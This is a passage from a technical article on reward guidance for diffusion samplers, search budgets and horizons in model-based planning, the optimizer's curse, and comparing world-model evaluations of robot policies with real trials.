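of the way, where erfi is a standard function called the imaginary error function. The variance shrinks to σ² exp(−2λσ²).

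| λσ² | Mean moves, exact | Mean moves, one draw | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.018 |

When λσ² is 1, the mean should move 67% of the way to the target, but it overshoots the target by 8%. The remaining variance is less than half what it should be. Weak guidance is almost correct, which fits the earlier result that ordinary and soft value steer the same way when the reward has little weight.

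The overshoot occurs because using one draw makes each push too strong. If the endpoints reachable from x have variance s², the exact gradient is the one-draw gradient divided by 1 + 2λs². The exact gradient is smaller because it gives most weight to endpoints near the target, where the reward is less steep. With λσ² = 1, the one-draw push is three times too strong at the start and about right at the end.

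A more accurate gradient of the expected reward would not help, because the sampler would still follow the wrong quantity. In this Gaussian case, the average endpoint gives the same guidance as a single sampled endpoint does on average. A deterministic flow map never overshoots the target, but it narrows the samples even more. With λ and σ² both equal to 1, Huang and colleagues' method moves the mean 96% of the way to the target and leaves 0.2% of the variance.

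These results assume that the sampler adds enough noise during sampling to make the finished sample independent of its starting noise. Practical samplers add less. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that adding less noise moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, which partly offsets the overshoot.

The benefit of using more draws grows slowly. Starting from the same noise, the finished sample with k draws differs from the one-draw result by at most a constant times √(log k), so going from 8 draws to 64 raises that limit by only 41%.

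Suppose the possible endpoints have a standard deviation of 1, their average is 6 units from the target, and λ is 1. The exact gradient depends mainly on endpoints about 4 units closer to the target than the average, but only about one endpoint in 32,000 is that close. By the bound in the proof, getting the right gradient on average takes at least 3,000 draws. If the average is 3 units from the target, the bound is only 8 draws.

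### Choosing between separate groups of outcomes

A second failure occurs when samples form separate groups. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two equally likely Gaussian clusters, one on each side of zero, with a penalty of R for ending on the negative side. Under the tilted distribution, the fraction of samples on the positive side is 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), or 99.3% if λR is 5. Guidance with any finite number of draws puts only half of them there.

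This happens because the reward is flat on both sides of a sudden step. A small change in x almost never changes any endpoint's reward, so every gradient is zero and the sampler runs unguided. The failure is caused by differentiating the reward, not by sampling the endpoints, so the gradient-free estimator of Potaptchik and colleagues would receive a signal whenever its draws included both clusters.

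When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step reward with a smooth bump on the positive side, one-draw guidance did send more samples there. But on a checkerboard of 18 separate squares, with a smooth reward centred on one point, guided samples were still too spread out. Their total variance was 1.93 with one draw and 1.40 with eight, compared with 0.46 for the exact tilted distribution.

The simplest remedy is *best-of-n*, which generates n complete samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the two-cluster case, it finds the better cluster with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Experiments matched this closely, with success rates of 74% for n = 2, 93% for n = 4 and 99.6% for n = 8.

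However, best-of-n doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. If λR is 1, that distribution puts 73% of samples in the better group, while best-of-8 still puts 99.6% there. How often best-of-n succeeds also depends on how common the better group is. If only 1% of samples belong to it, the best of 16 comes from that group 15% of the time.

### Damping the reward

Since the one-draw push is too strong by a known factor in the Gaussian case, Dandapanthula and Boffi divide it by that factor. They replace λ with

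λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λs_t²), where s_t² = σ²(1 − t)² / [(1 − t)² + t²σ²]

With λ and σ² both equal to 1, the reward scale starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 halfway and ends at 1. This scaling gives exactly the right distribution for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, without extra computation.

A smaller constant scale cannot do the same, because one that moves the mean 67% of the way leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%. For other distributions, the user has to tune σ by trial and error. Damping only partly corrected the samples when the reward had two peaks, and it does not solve the problem of choosing between groups.

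Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, using Diamond Maps to predict endpoints. With a reward for brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the picture. With a reward for blueness, it produced a flat blue image without the artist and candles described in the prompt. Damped guidance kept the welder, the artist and the warm candlelight.

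These comparisons used four images per setting, judged by eye, and their reward scales differed. The damped runs had a nominal λ of 100, but with the usual σ = 0.1, the formula reduces this to 33 at the start and 34 halfway through. The ordinary guided runs used 50 or 100, and further undamped runs at a reduced scale used 30 or 50. Some of the improvement over ordinary guidance may therefore come from weaker guidance overall, not from the way damping changes over time.

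Another test used a prompt describing a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward was based on whether a vision-language model judged the word "ECLIPSE" to be clearly readable. The table gives the average probability that this model assigned to "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Guidance | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| One draw | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
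| Eight draws | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| One draw, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

One-draw guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damping avoided this, but its advantage over no guidance was within the margin of error. With 16 images to choose from, all four methods did about equally well. For a reward like this one, a user might do better to generate several unguided images and keep the best.

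### What the convergence proofs cover

Holderrieth and colleagues and Potaptchik and colleagues prove that their estimators are *consistent*, which means they approach the exact answer as the number of draws grows. This does not contradict the overshoot, which occurs with a fixed number of draws. For a perfectly trained map, K sampling steps and N draws per step, Potaptchik and colleagues bound the distance between the generated and tilted distributions by

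C(1/√K + 1/N)

The constant C grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an image has thousands. Doubling N halves the second term of the limit, but the limit may be enormous before that reduction. The proof also requires regularity conditions, and the gradient-based estimator needs a differentiable reward. The step reward in the two-cluster example is not differentiable.

When an outcome is rare, an estimate from eight draws can be far from the limit. Eight perfect draws include a 1% outcome only 7.7% of the time, so the estimated soft value for sample B is usually 0. If the rare endpoint appears once, the estimate jumps to 7.9. The true value is 5.4, but the average estimate is only 0.6. A sampler comparing B with sample A, which always earns 2, would wrongly favour A 92% of the time. If distillation has removed the rare endpoint from the map, more draws won't produce it.

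Training can avoid the small-sample bias. The gradient estimate is a ratio of two noisy averages, which is biased even when each average is unbiased. Potaptchik and colleagues multiply the equation for the ideal guidance by the denominator, which leaves a condition that training can estimate without bias from individual draws. They use this condition to fine-tune a generator for one reward, but each new reward requires new training. In their two-dimensional example, the fine-tuned model was closer to the target by one measure of distance than guidance with 128 draws, but the gradient-free estimator was closer by another measure.

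### Results on image models

Holderrieth and colleagues applied Weighted Diamond Maps to a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev. They guided it with four models that score images for human preference or agreement with the prompt, then tested the images on GenEval, which was not part of the reward.

| Method | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Flow map without guidance | 0.57 | 11 |
| Guidance through one flow-map endpoint | 0.737 | 46 |
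| Best of 64 | 0.748 | 703 |
| Weighted Diamond Maps, 64 draws | 0.785 | 483 |

More sampling steps eventually made single-endpoint guidance worse, while more draws kept improving Diamond Maps. On SANA-Sprint, a faster model, Diamond Maps scored 0.83 in 10 seconds, while best-of-n scored 0.79 in 15 seconds. Four draws gave the best trade-off on SANA-Sprint, and further draws helped less than they did on FLUX.

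The consistency proof does not cover the version that produced these results. In high dimensions, the correction terms in the weights became so large that they outweighed the reward, so Holderrieth and colleagues used weights based on the reward alone. They kept the corrections in the gradient but rescaled each term to the same length. The method also returns the highest-scoring image among all the endpoints it generated. With 64 draws at each of 10 guided steps, it can generate up to 640 endpoints, so part of the gain may come from having more images to choose from.

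Potaptchik and colleagues steered an ImageNet generator towards higher-scoring pictures of tabby cats. Guidance with a single draw per step achieved a higher average reward than the best of 1,000 unguided images, with less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. But a high reward does not show that the value estimates are accurate, because overshooting also raises the reward. The researchers therefore scored the images with preference models not used for guidance, and found that these scores did not decline. This makes severe over-optimisation less likely, but the scores don't measure whether the images have the right variety.

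### Luck mistaken for control

Soft value treats chance events as if later steps could still steer them, which is a problem when a diffusion model plans a robot's actions. A diffusion planner such as Diffuser generates a whole trajectory, including the agent's actions and the states that follow. Guidance makes high-reward trajectories more likely by changing both, although the agent controls only the actions.

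Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise gives nothing, while a safe action always gives 5. The gamble's expected reward is 1, but its soft value is log(0.9 + 0.1 × e¹⁰), or about 7.7. The planner therefore chooses the gamble, with a regret of 4. The gamble succeeds in 99.96% of the guided plans, although its real success rate is still 10%.

If the original model chooses the two actions equally often, exact guidance raises the share of gambles to 94% and lowers the average real reward from 3 to about 1.25.

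A more accurate estimator makes this planner worse. With eight draws, there is a 43% chance that none of the imagined gambles succeeds, in which case the planner correctly chooses the safe action. With 64 draws, it almost always gambles. Weaker guidance helps, because the safe action has the higher soft value if the planner multiplies all rewards by less than 0.44.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces this optimism to treating the environment's random transitions as something that the agent can change. The remedy is to hold the transition probabilities fixed and apply the exponential only to the agent's choices:

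Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ p(a | s) exp Q(s, a)

Here p(a | s) is the original policy and s′ is the next state. The first line averages over chance, and the second tilts the choice of action toward higher scores. In the example, the gamble now scores 1 and the safe action scores 5, so the planner picks the safe action 98% of the time and earns an average of 4.93.

The same problem affects models that choose actions by conditioning on a high return, such as Decision Transformer. If the recorded data contain these two actions and a user asks for a return of 10, every matching example is a gamble that happened to succeed. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that such models can fail badly in random environments. Its method, ESPER, groups trajectories independently of the environment's randomness, then conditions on each group's average return. Successful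 and failed gambles fall into the same group, with an average return of 1. This works only if the learned groups separate decisions from luck.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor et al., 2022) separates the agent's choices from the environment's responses and picks the choice whose worst predicted outcome is best. This reduces optimism in simulated driving, but it can be too cautious, since it would reject a 99% chance of a reward of 10 in favour of a certain reward of 5.

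*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang et al., 2022) instead conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future and penalises the summary for containing information about chance events.

The generative model can instead produce only actions, while a separate network, the critic, predicts their average return. Kim guides robot policies this way with two methods, VaLoP and VaLoP-Fast, which raised the success rate on the LIBERO simulated manipulation tasks from 61.4% to 66.3% and 67.0%, respectively. An accurate critic would score the gamble at 1, because it averages over chance outcomes before guidance begins. The LIBERO results don't test this advantage directly, since Kim did not vary how much the outcomes depended on chance.

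## Deciding how hard and how far ahead to search

Anyone who runs a planner has to choose its horizon and its *search budget*, the number of plans it scores before picking one. A larger budget can turn up a better plan, but it also gives the planner more chances to find a plan that the model overrates. A longer horizon includes later consequences, but predictions usually get worse with every step.

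### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten options are equally good, and the planner's score for each contains an independent Gaussian error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the planner picks the option with the highest score, which usually has a positive error. According to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the average error of the chosen option is 1.54 with 10 options, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000.

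James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any errors that average zero. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best option. On average, the best option's score equals its true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. The winner's average score therefore cannot be lower than its average true value.

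The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. With three equally good options, the winner's average error is 0.85. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and the average error falls to 0.54. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

Errors that all options share do not contribute to the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the average error of the higher-scoring option is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If both options always have the same error, the average is zero.

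Search can improve decisions even when it overrates the winner. Suppose the true values of the options also follow a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring option out of 10 then has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 1,000 options, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29, so the overrating and the real gain both more than double.

### When the planner can steer towards errors

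A learned model's errors are rarely independent. For example, a model trained on gentle pushes may overrate every hard push. Suppose 1% of the options in the last example fall in a region where the model always predicts a value of 10 but the true value is −1.

| Options scored | Predicted, independent errors | Achieved, independent errors | Predicted, with flawed region | Achieved, with flawed region |
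|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.92 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.64 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.00 | −1.00 |

With ten options, the planner usually misses the flaw and makes a fairly good choice. With 1,000, it almost always finds the flaw and does worse than picking at random.

This planner draws its options at random, whereas the cross-entropy method repeatedly refits its sampling to the best-scoring sequences and can therefore move towards the flaw. If the flawed region contains only one in 1,000 of the initial samples, a first round of 300 has a 26% chance of hitting it. Any hit then shifts the next round's sampling towards that region. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how the search lowers the predicted cost while moving away from the actions in the training data, because nothing in the usual objective keeps it near them.

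Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, saw this happen in simulated control tasks. In one task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The model predicted collisions between the ball and the cup when given recorded actions, but the planner found actions for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup. In another task, the planner found actions that the model predicted would make a humanoid float in mid-air.

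Lutter and colleagues also compared each plan's predicted reward with the reward it obtained. The predictions were rarely too high when plans were made with the true simulator, but they often were with the learned models, and at almost every time step on the humanoid task. Averaging rewards over an ensemble of models doubled the reward on the ball task for one type of network, but it did not stop the exploitation.

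World models have improved much since then, but the failure persists. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tested planners that use DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, two world models that predict image features. The planners score each plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and a goal image. In one task from Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation problems, the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but they left it half open. The plan with the smallest predicted distance under DINO-WM failed on 68 of 112 Metaworld tasks. In all 68, the real distance was larger than the predicted distance, with a median ratio of 2.3.

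### Values of states that the agent never visits

Errors in the value function can mislead an agent in a similar way. In Dyna, an approach from 1990, an agent updates its values using imagined transitions as well as real ones. After an imagined step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, point out that s′ may be a state that never occurs. Real experience then never corrects its value, which may be whatever the network produced before training. If that value is 50, γ is 0.9 and the step has no reward, the update pulls the value of the real state s towards 45. The agent may then head for a reward that does not exist. The researchers call such values *hallucinated*.

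Aminmansour and colleagues address this problem with a predecessor model, which takes a real state and predicts which states could have come before it. The agent then updates the values of the imagined states using the values of real ones, instead of the other way round. In an environment built to provoke the problem, earlier versions of Dyna failed with an imperfect model and the new version did not. The same pattern appeared on three standard tasks. The most likely previous state depends on how the agent behaves, so the correct prediction changes during training. The researchers partly avoided this by collecting the model's training data with one fixed policy.

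Offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data, has a related difficulty that Anya Sims and colleagues named the *edge-of-reach problem* in 2024. Many offline methods simulate just a few steps from each recorded state. With five-step rollouts, a state five steps away from all the recorded ones can appear only at the end of a rollout. Training uses the estimated value of that state to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the estimate itself. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to move towards that state, and the error spreads back to earlier states.

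This can happen even if every imagined state is possible. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact dynamics, existing offline methods failed. Those methods subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain. The penalty had been hiding the problem, but an exact model has no uncertainty to penalize.

### Why search can fail with an accurate model

Chang and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much of the blame for failed searches on inaccurate models. They start with an example in which both the model and the value function are perfect. An agent moves along a chain of states and gets a reward only at the end. At each step, one of A actions moves it forward, and every other action puts it in a state with no reward and no exit. The planner draws m random sequences of n actions each. The probability that at least one of them keeps moving forward is

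1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, this probability falls quickly as the horizon grows:

| Horizon | Probability of finding a useful sequence |
|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% |

An agent could avoid this failure by looking one step ahead and trusting the value function, which is perfect here. Practical planners also draw some of their candidates from a learned policy. If that policy picked the right action 90% of the time, 35% of its ten-step sequences would succeed. The example therefore shows that blind search fails at long horizons, but not how often a guided planner would.

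Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment with two algorithms that learn similar models. TD-MPC2 uses its model to plan, while MR.Q uses its model only to learn a useful representation of states and actions, and chooses actions with a policy network. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and measured the effect on 17 simulated control tasks. Search lowered MR.Q's performance on 16 of the tasks but raised TD-MPC2's on 12.

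On a task in which a two-legged walker has to run, search lowered MR.Q's score by 263 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 158. Differences in accuracy do not explain this. MR.Q predicted the next states slightly more accurately than TD-MPC2, and the errors in the values that guide the search were almost equal, at 12.5 and 12.2.

### How search makes values too high

Chang and colleagues trace the damage to a mismatch between acting and learning. Both algorithms train their value function with the target

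r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where π is the policy network. When π also controls the agent, it tries the actions that the value function overrates, and the disappointing results correct the values. When a planner controls the agent, the data contain the planner's actions instead. The value function may overrate an action that π would take, and the agent may never try it. The planner then uses the inflated values to score its plans.

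Using the planner's own actions in the targets would remove the mismatch but would require a separate search for each of the 256 transitions in a training batch.

The measurements fit this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q made the value function overestimate the agent's real returns on almost every task. Search helped on only one task, controlling a four-legged ant, and that task had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its values were much too high on the five tasks where search hurt it.

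The remedy is to train ten value functions and always use the lowest of their estimates. This reverses the optimizer's curse, because the lowest of ten independent estimates is on average about 1.54 standard deviations too low. Suppose the ten functions value a familiar plan at 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar one at 55, with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate is then about 48.5 for the familiar plan and about 39.6 for the unfamiliar one, so the planner picks the familiar plan.

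The resulting algorithm, MRS.Q, uses the minimum both to train the value functions and to score the end of each imagined trajectory. Chang and colleagues tested it on more than 50 tasks from the Gym, DeepMind Control and HumanoidBench collections. The scales in the table differ between collections, but higher is always better.

| Algorithm | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
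|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Reducing the number of value functions from ten to two lowered the Gym score by 0.63, while increasing it to 20 made little difference. Keeping the minimum in training but scoring plans by the average lowered the score by 0.33.

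On DeepMind Control, however, MR.Q without search beats MRS.Q and takes much less computation. The minimum also helped TD-MPC2 less, raising its Gym score by only 0.07, which was within the margin of error. TD-MPC2 was more than a point behind MRS.Q, so overestimation is unlikely to explain most of that gap.

### Is compounding error the main obstacle?

The more common view is that planning fails because prediction errors grow from one imagined step to the next, a problem called *compounding error*. Worst-case guarantees such as the simulation lemma also weaken as the horizon grows. Aminmansour and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Holland, Talvitie and Bowling, which trained models specifically to limit compounding error. The models' errors still eventually obscured any useful signal in the imagined trajectories.

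Chang and colleagues' experiments do not contradict that result, because their planners look only three steps ahead. One reason for such a short horizon is to limit compounding error. The experiments show that two models with similar errors can lead to opposite results over three steps, but not that a ten-step or fifty-step search would work with the same models.

Long rollouts can score plans accurately enough to rank them even when many details of the predicted paths are wrong. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, trained a model on five-step predictions and found that its 30-step predictions still reliably ranked an expert's actions above altered versions of them.

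Jia and colleagues offer a way to find out which obstacle a particular planner faces. They take a plan that is known to work and score it with the planner's own cost function. If the known plan scores better than every candidate the planner tried, the search missed a better-scoring plan, which they call a *search failure*. If some candidate scores at least as well as the known plan, it is a *scoring failure*.

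On PushT, the block-pushing task, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. On Metaworld, all 67 failures with DINO-WM were scoring failures, although the cost function itself worked well. It ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time when computed from real outcomes, but 54% of the time, close to chance, when computed from predicted outcomes.

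They then made the model less precise by storing its parameters with fewer bits, while keeping PushT and the planner the same. For DINO-WM, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 91% at four. Model error can therefore be the main obstacle, depending on the model and the task.

### Choosing the horizon

In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which became a standard way to limit compounding error. It starts many short rollouts from states the agent has visited, instead of simulating whole episodes from the beginning. Some of those states come from late in an episode, so the policy can learn about late events without a long chain of predictions. A worst-case analysis suggested not using the model at all, but the researchers found that measured errors were small enough to justify short rollouts. Single-step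 rollouts already worked well, and on one task the researchers increased the length from 1 to 15 steps as the model improved.

Another approach is to plan with a lower discount factor than the one that defines the real goal. Arumugam and colleagues discuss a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that limits the loss from planning this way. If γ is the real discount factor and γ′ the one used for planning, the loss is at most

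R(γ − γ′) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)] + [2R / (1 − γ′)²] × √(L / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of samples of each action in each state, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and the second is the loss from errors in the model. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, lowering γ′ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90, but it cuts the factor in front of the square root from 20,000 to 200 and can also reduce L.

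No policy can be worth more than 100 in this case, so the bound is too loose to pick a setting. Arumugam and colleagues therefore tested planning discounts directly in random environments with ten states. An intermediate discount worked best, and the best discount rose as the model learned from more data. Planning as if the agent would sometimes act at random had a similar effect, because it lowers the value of plans that work only if every step goes as predicted.

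A horizon can also be too short. Alrasheed and colleagues gave a planner the real simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions were exact. The planner searched for five-step plans that ended as close as possible to a target. Across 16 Metaworld tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead, but 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, the planner succeeded about as often on the distant targets, at 40%.

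The cause is how the planner scores its plans. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to get behind an object, and a five-step plan that does so scores worse than one that moves straight towards the target. Making the learned model 81 times larger did not increase the distance at which five-step plans were useful. For distant goals, a planner that replanned every few steps succeeded in 30% of episodes. Predicting as far as the goal raised the success rate to 47%, and giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%.

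Predicting further ahead than the robot acts before replanning causes a different problem. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* studies planners that predict H steps but execute only the first K before replanning. These planners usually score each plan by its state at step H, which the controller never reaches by following that plan.

Suppose a planner predicts ten steps and executes five. One plan moves the cup to the shelf in the first five steps and then holds it there. Another waits for five steps and then moves the cup. Both plans lead to the same predicted state at step ten, so the planner may choose to wait. Five steps later it faces the same choice, and it could keep waiting forever. Every prediction was correct, but an observer might still blame the world model.

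Scoring the predicted state at step K fixed this problem on PushT and on TwoRoom, a navigation task. Adding up the cost at every step helped on a wider set of tasks. Neither change is enough when the route to the goal first leads away from it. On a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best method that relied on a single predicted score succeeded 26.5% of the time. Waypoints, like the expert's subgoals, give a short plan a target it can reach, and methods that planned through them succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time.

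### Testing the search budget and the horizon

To find good settings, a tester can hold everything else fixed and compare what the planner predicts with what it achieves:

1. Freeze the model, the reward function and any value function, and choose a set of starting states.
2. Keep the horizon fixed and run the planner from every state with increasing budgets, such as 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 sequences.
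3. Execute each chosen plan to the end without replanning, and record its predicted and achieved returns.
4. Choose the budget with the best achieved return, then repeat the test with increasing horizons.
5. Plot the average predicted and achieved returns against each setting.

The predicted and actual returns must cover the same steps. If the prediction includes a learned value for everything after the horizon, the tester has to let the agent continue with its usual policy and include the later rewards in the actual return. In a random environment, the tester needs to run each plan several times to average out chance.

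A widening gap has different meanings, depending on what happens to the achieved return:

| As the budget rises | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both returns rise, but the predicted return rises faster | The search finds better plans and also larger errors | Keep searching if the gain is worth the computation |
| The predicted return rises and the achieved return stays flat | The remaining differences in score are mostly error | Stop where the achieved return levels off |
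| The predicted return rises and the achieved return falls | The planner is exploiting the model | Return to the smaller budget and keep the search near familiar actions |
| Both returns stay low | The search misses good plans, or the model undervalues them | Score a plan that is known to work |

The earlier table of predicted and achieved values shows the first and third patterns. The chain of states produces the last pattern. The planner predicts zero reward and receives none, so the predicted and achieved values match even though a better plan exists.

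Jia and colleagues ran a similar test with a search four times larger than usual. On PushT, tasks with larger falls in predicted cost also tended to have larger falls in real cost, with rank correlations of 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM. The larger search solved 70 of the 96 PushT tasks with either model, up from 62 for DINO-WM and 68 for JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the correlations with real cost were −0.10 and −0.02. Successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM. That rise could easily be chance, because even 112 tasks can be too few to detect a moderate change.

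More search can help a great deal even when the model often misjudges plans. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) increased the number of sequences a JEPA-WM planner searched on PushT from 320 to 9,000. The success rate of a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. But after the larger search, the top-scoring sequence in the final round did no better than a random one from that round. The search had narrowed to a good group of plans, and the score no longer predicted which of them would work.

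A longer horizon can widen the gap between predicted and actual reward simply because the model gets less accurate with distance. To separate this from the effect of selecting the highest-scoring plan, the tester can also execute some randomly chosen plans. Suppose that, at 20 steps, the model overestimates random plans by 3 points on average and the planner's picks by 12. Selecting the highest-scoring plan accounts for the extra 9 points. A smaller search budget could reduce those 9 points, but only a better model or a shorter horizon would reduce the first 3.

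A longer horizon also has more possible plans, so a fixed budget covers a smaller share of them. If the achieved return falls at a longer horizon, a larger budget is worth testing there. If the return recovers, the search was too small. If the predicted return rises but the achieved return does not, the extra steps are adding more error than useful information.

Replanning can hide differences between settings and also save computation, so the last check is to turn it back on. In Zhang and Li's tests on PointMaze, a navigation task, a single JEPA-WM plan succeeded 61.8% of the time with the small budget and 77.1% with the large one. With replanning, the rates were 89.6% and 91.0%. Replanning six times with the small budget required scoring 1,920 sequences per episode, while one large search required 9,000 and succeeded less often. On PushT, one large search did better, succeeding 67.4% of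 the time compared with 36.1% for replanning with the small budget.

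## Comparing imagined outcomes with real ones

The tests in the last section compare predicted and achieved returns for the plans that one planner picks. Robotics researchers make the same comparison for whole policies by running each one in a world model and on a real robot from the same starting scenes, then comparing the success rates. If the rates agree, developers can test new policies in the model and save most of the robot time. *WorldModelGym*, Reka's benchmark for world models, points out that this approach assumes the same actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes in the model as in reality, and that developers rarely test the assumption directly.

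Inside the model, the policy receives a starting image and picks its first actions. The model generates the next images, and the policy uses them to pick its next actions. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input) judges whether the video shows the task completed.

### What each measure misses

Suppose a tester runs five policies from the same 100 scenes in the model and in reality:

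| Policy | Real successes | Imagined successes | Real failures that became imagined successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 of 90 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 2 of 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 2 of 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 75 | 20 of 30 |
| 5 | 85 | 60 | 3 of 15 |

The correlation between real and imagined success is 0.94, but a developer who trusts the model would deploy policy 4, which succeeds 15 percentage points less often than policy 5. The correlation is high because the model separates the three bad policies from the two good ones, and the wide gap between those groups largely determines the result.

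The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) weights ranking errors by their cost. For each policy, the tester finds all the policies that the model ranks on the wrong side of it and records the largest difference in real success. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [1 if the model orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

R is the real success rate. In the example, only policies 4 and 5 are in the wrong order, so MMRV is (0.15 + 0.15)/5 = 0.06.

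A *false success* is an imagined success where the real attempt fails. Each measure can look good for a bad model:

| Measure | Value in the example | A bad model it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias (imagined minus real success) | −8 points | One that overrates one policy by 30 points and underrates another by 30 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | One that halves every success rate |
| MMRV | 0.06 | One that ranks every policy correctly but predicts success rates below 5% |
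| False successes, as a share of real failures | 9% | One that always predicts failure |

The false-success rate should also be reported separately for each policy. In the example, it is 9% overall but 67% for policy 4, which is why the model overrates that policy.

Chance makes false successes harder to count. If a policy succeeds in half of its attempts from the same scene, even a perfect model will predict success in half of the cases where the real attempt fails. The tester therefore has to run each scene several times in both the model and the real environment and compare the success rates.

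### What the robot studies found

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. The team tested eight policies on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the eight-second videos. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. Success rates were lower in the generated videos than on the real robot, but the model ranked the policies accurately.

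The team then edited the starting images to add new objects, backgrounds or distracting toys, and rebuilt those scenes on a real table. The model predicted that having to handle an unfamiliar object would lower the best policy's performance most, followed by a new background. Across conditions, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86. MMRV was 0.06, so the model ranked at least one pair of conditions in the wrong order. The model could also predict some dangerous failures. In one of its videos, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand, and the team saw the same behaviour when they rebuilt the scene with props.

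In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found both pessimism and optimism in the same world model. They used the LIBERO robot simulator in place of reality and GPT-4o as the judge. Their main policy was OpenVLA, which had produced some of the world model's training data, and they also tested it with random noise added to its actions.

| Policy and tasks | Success in the simulator | Success in the world model |
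|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

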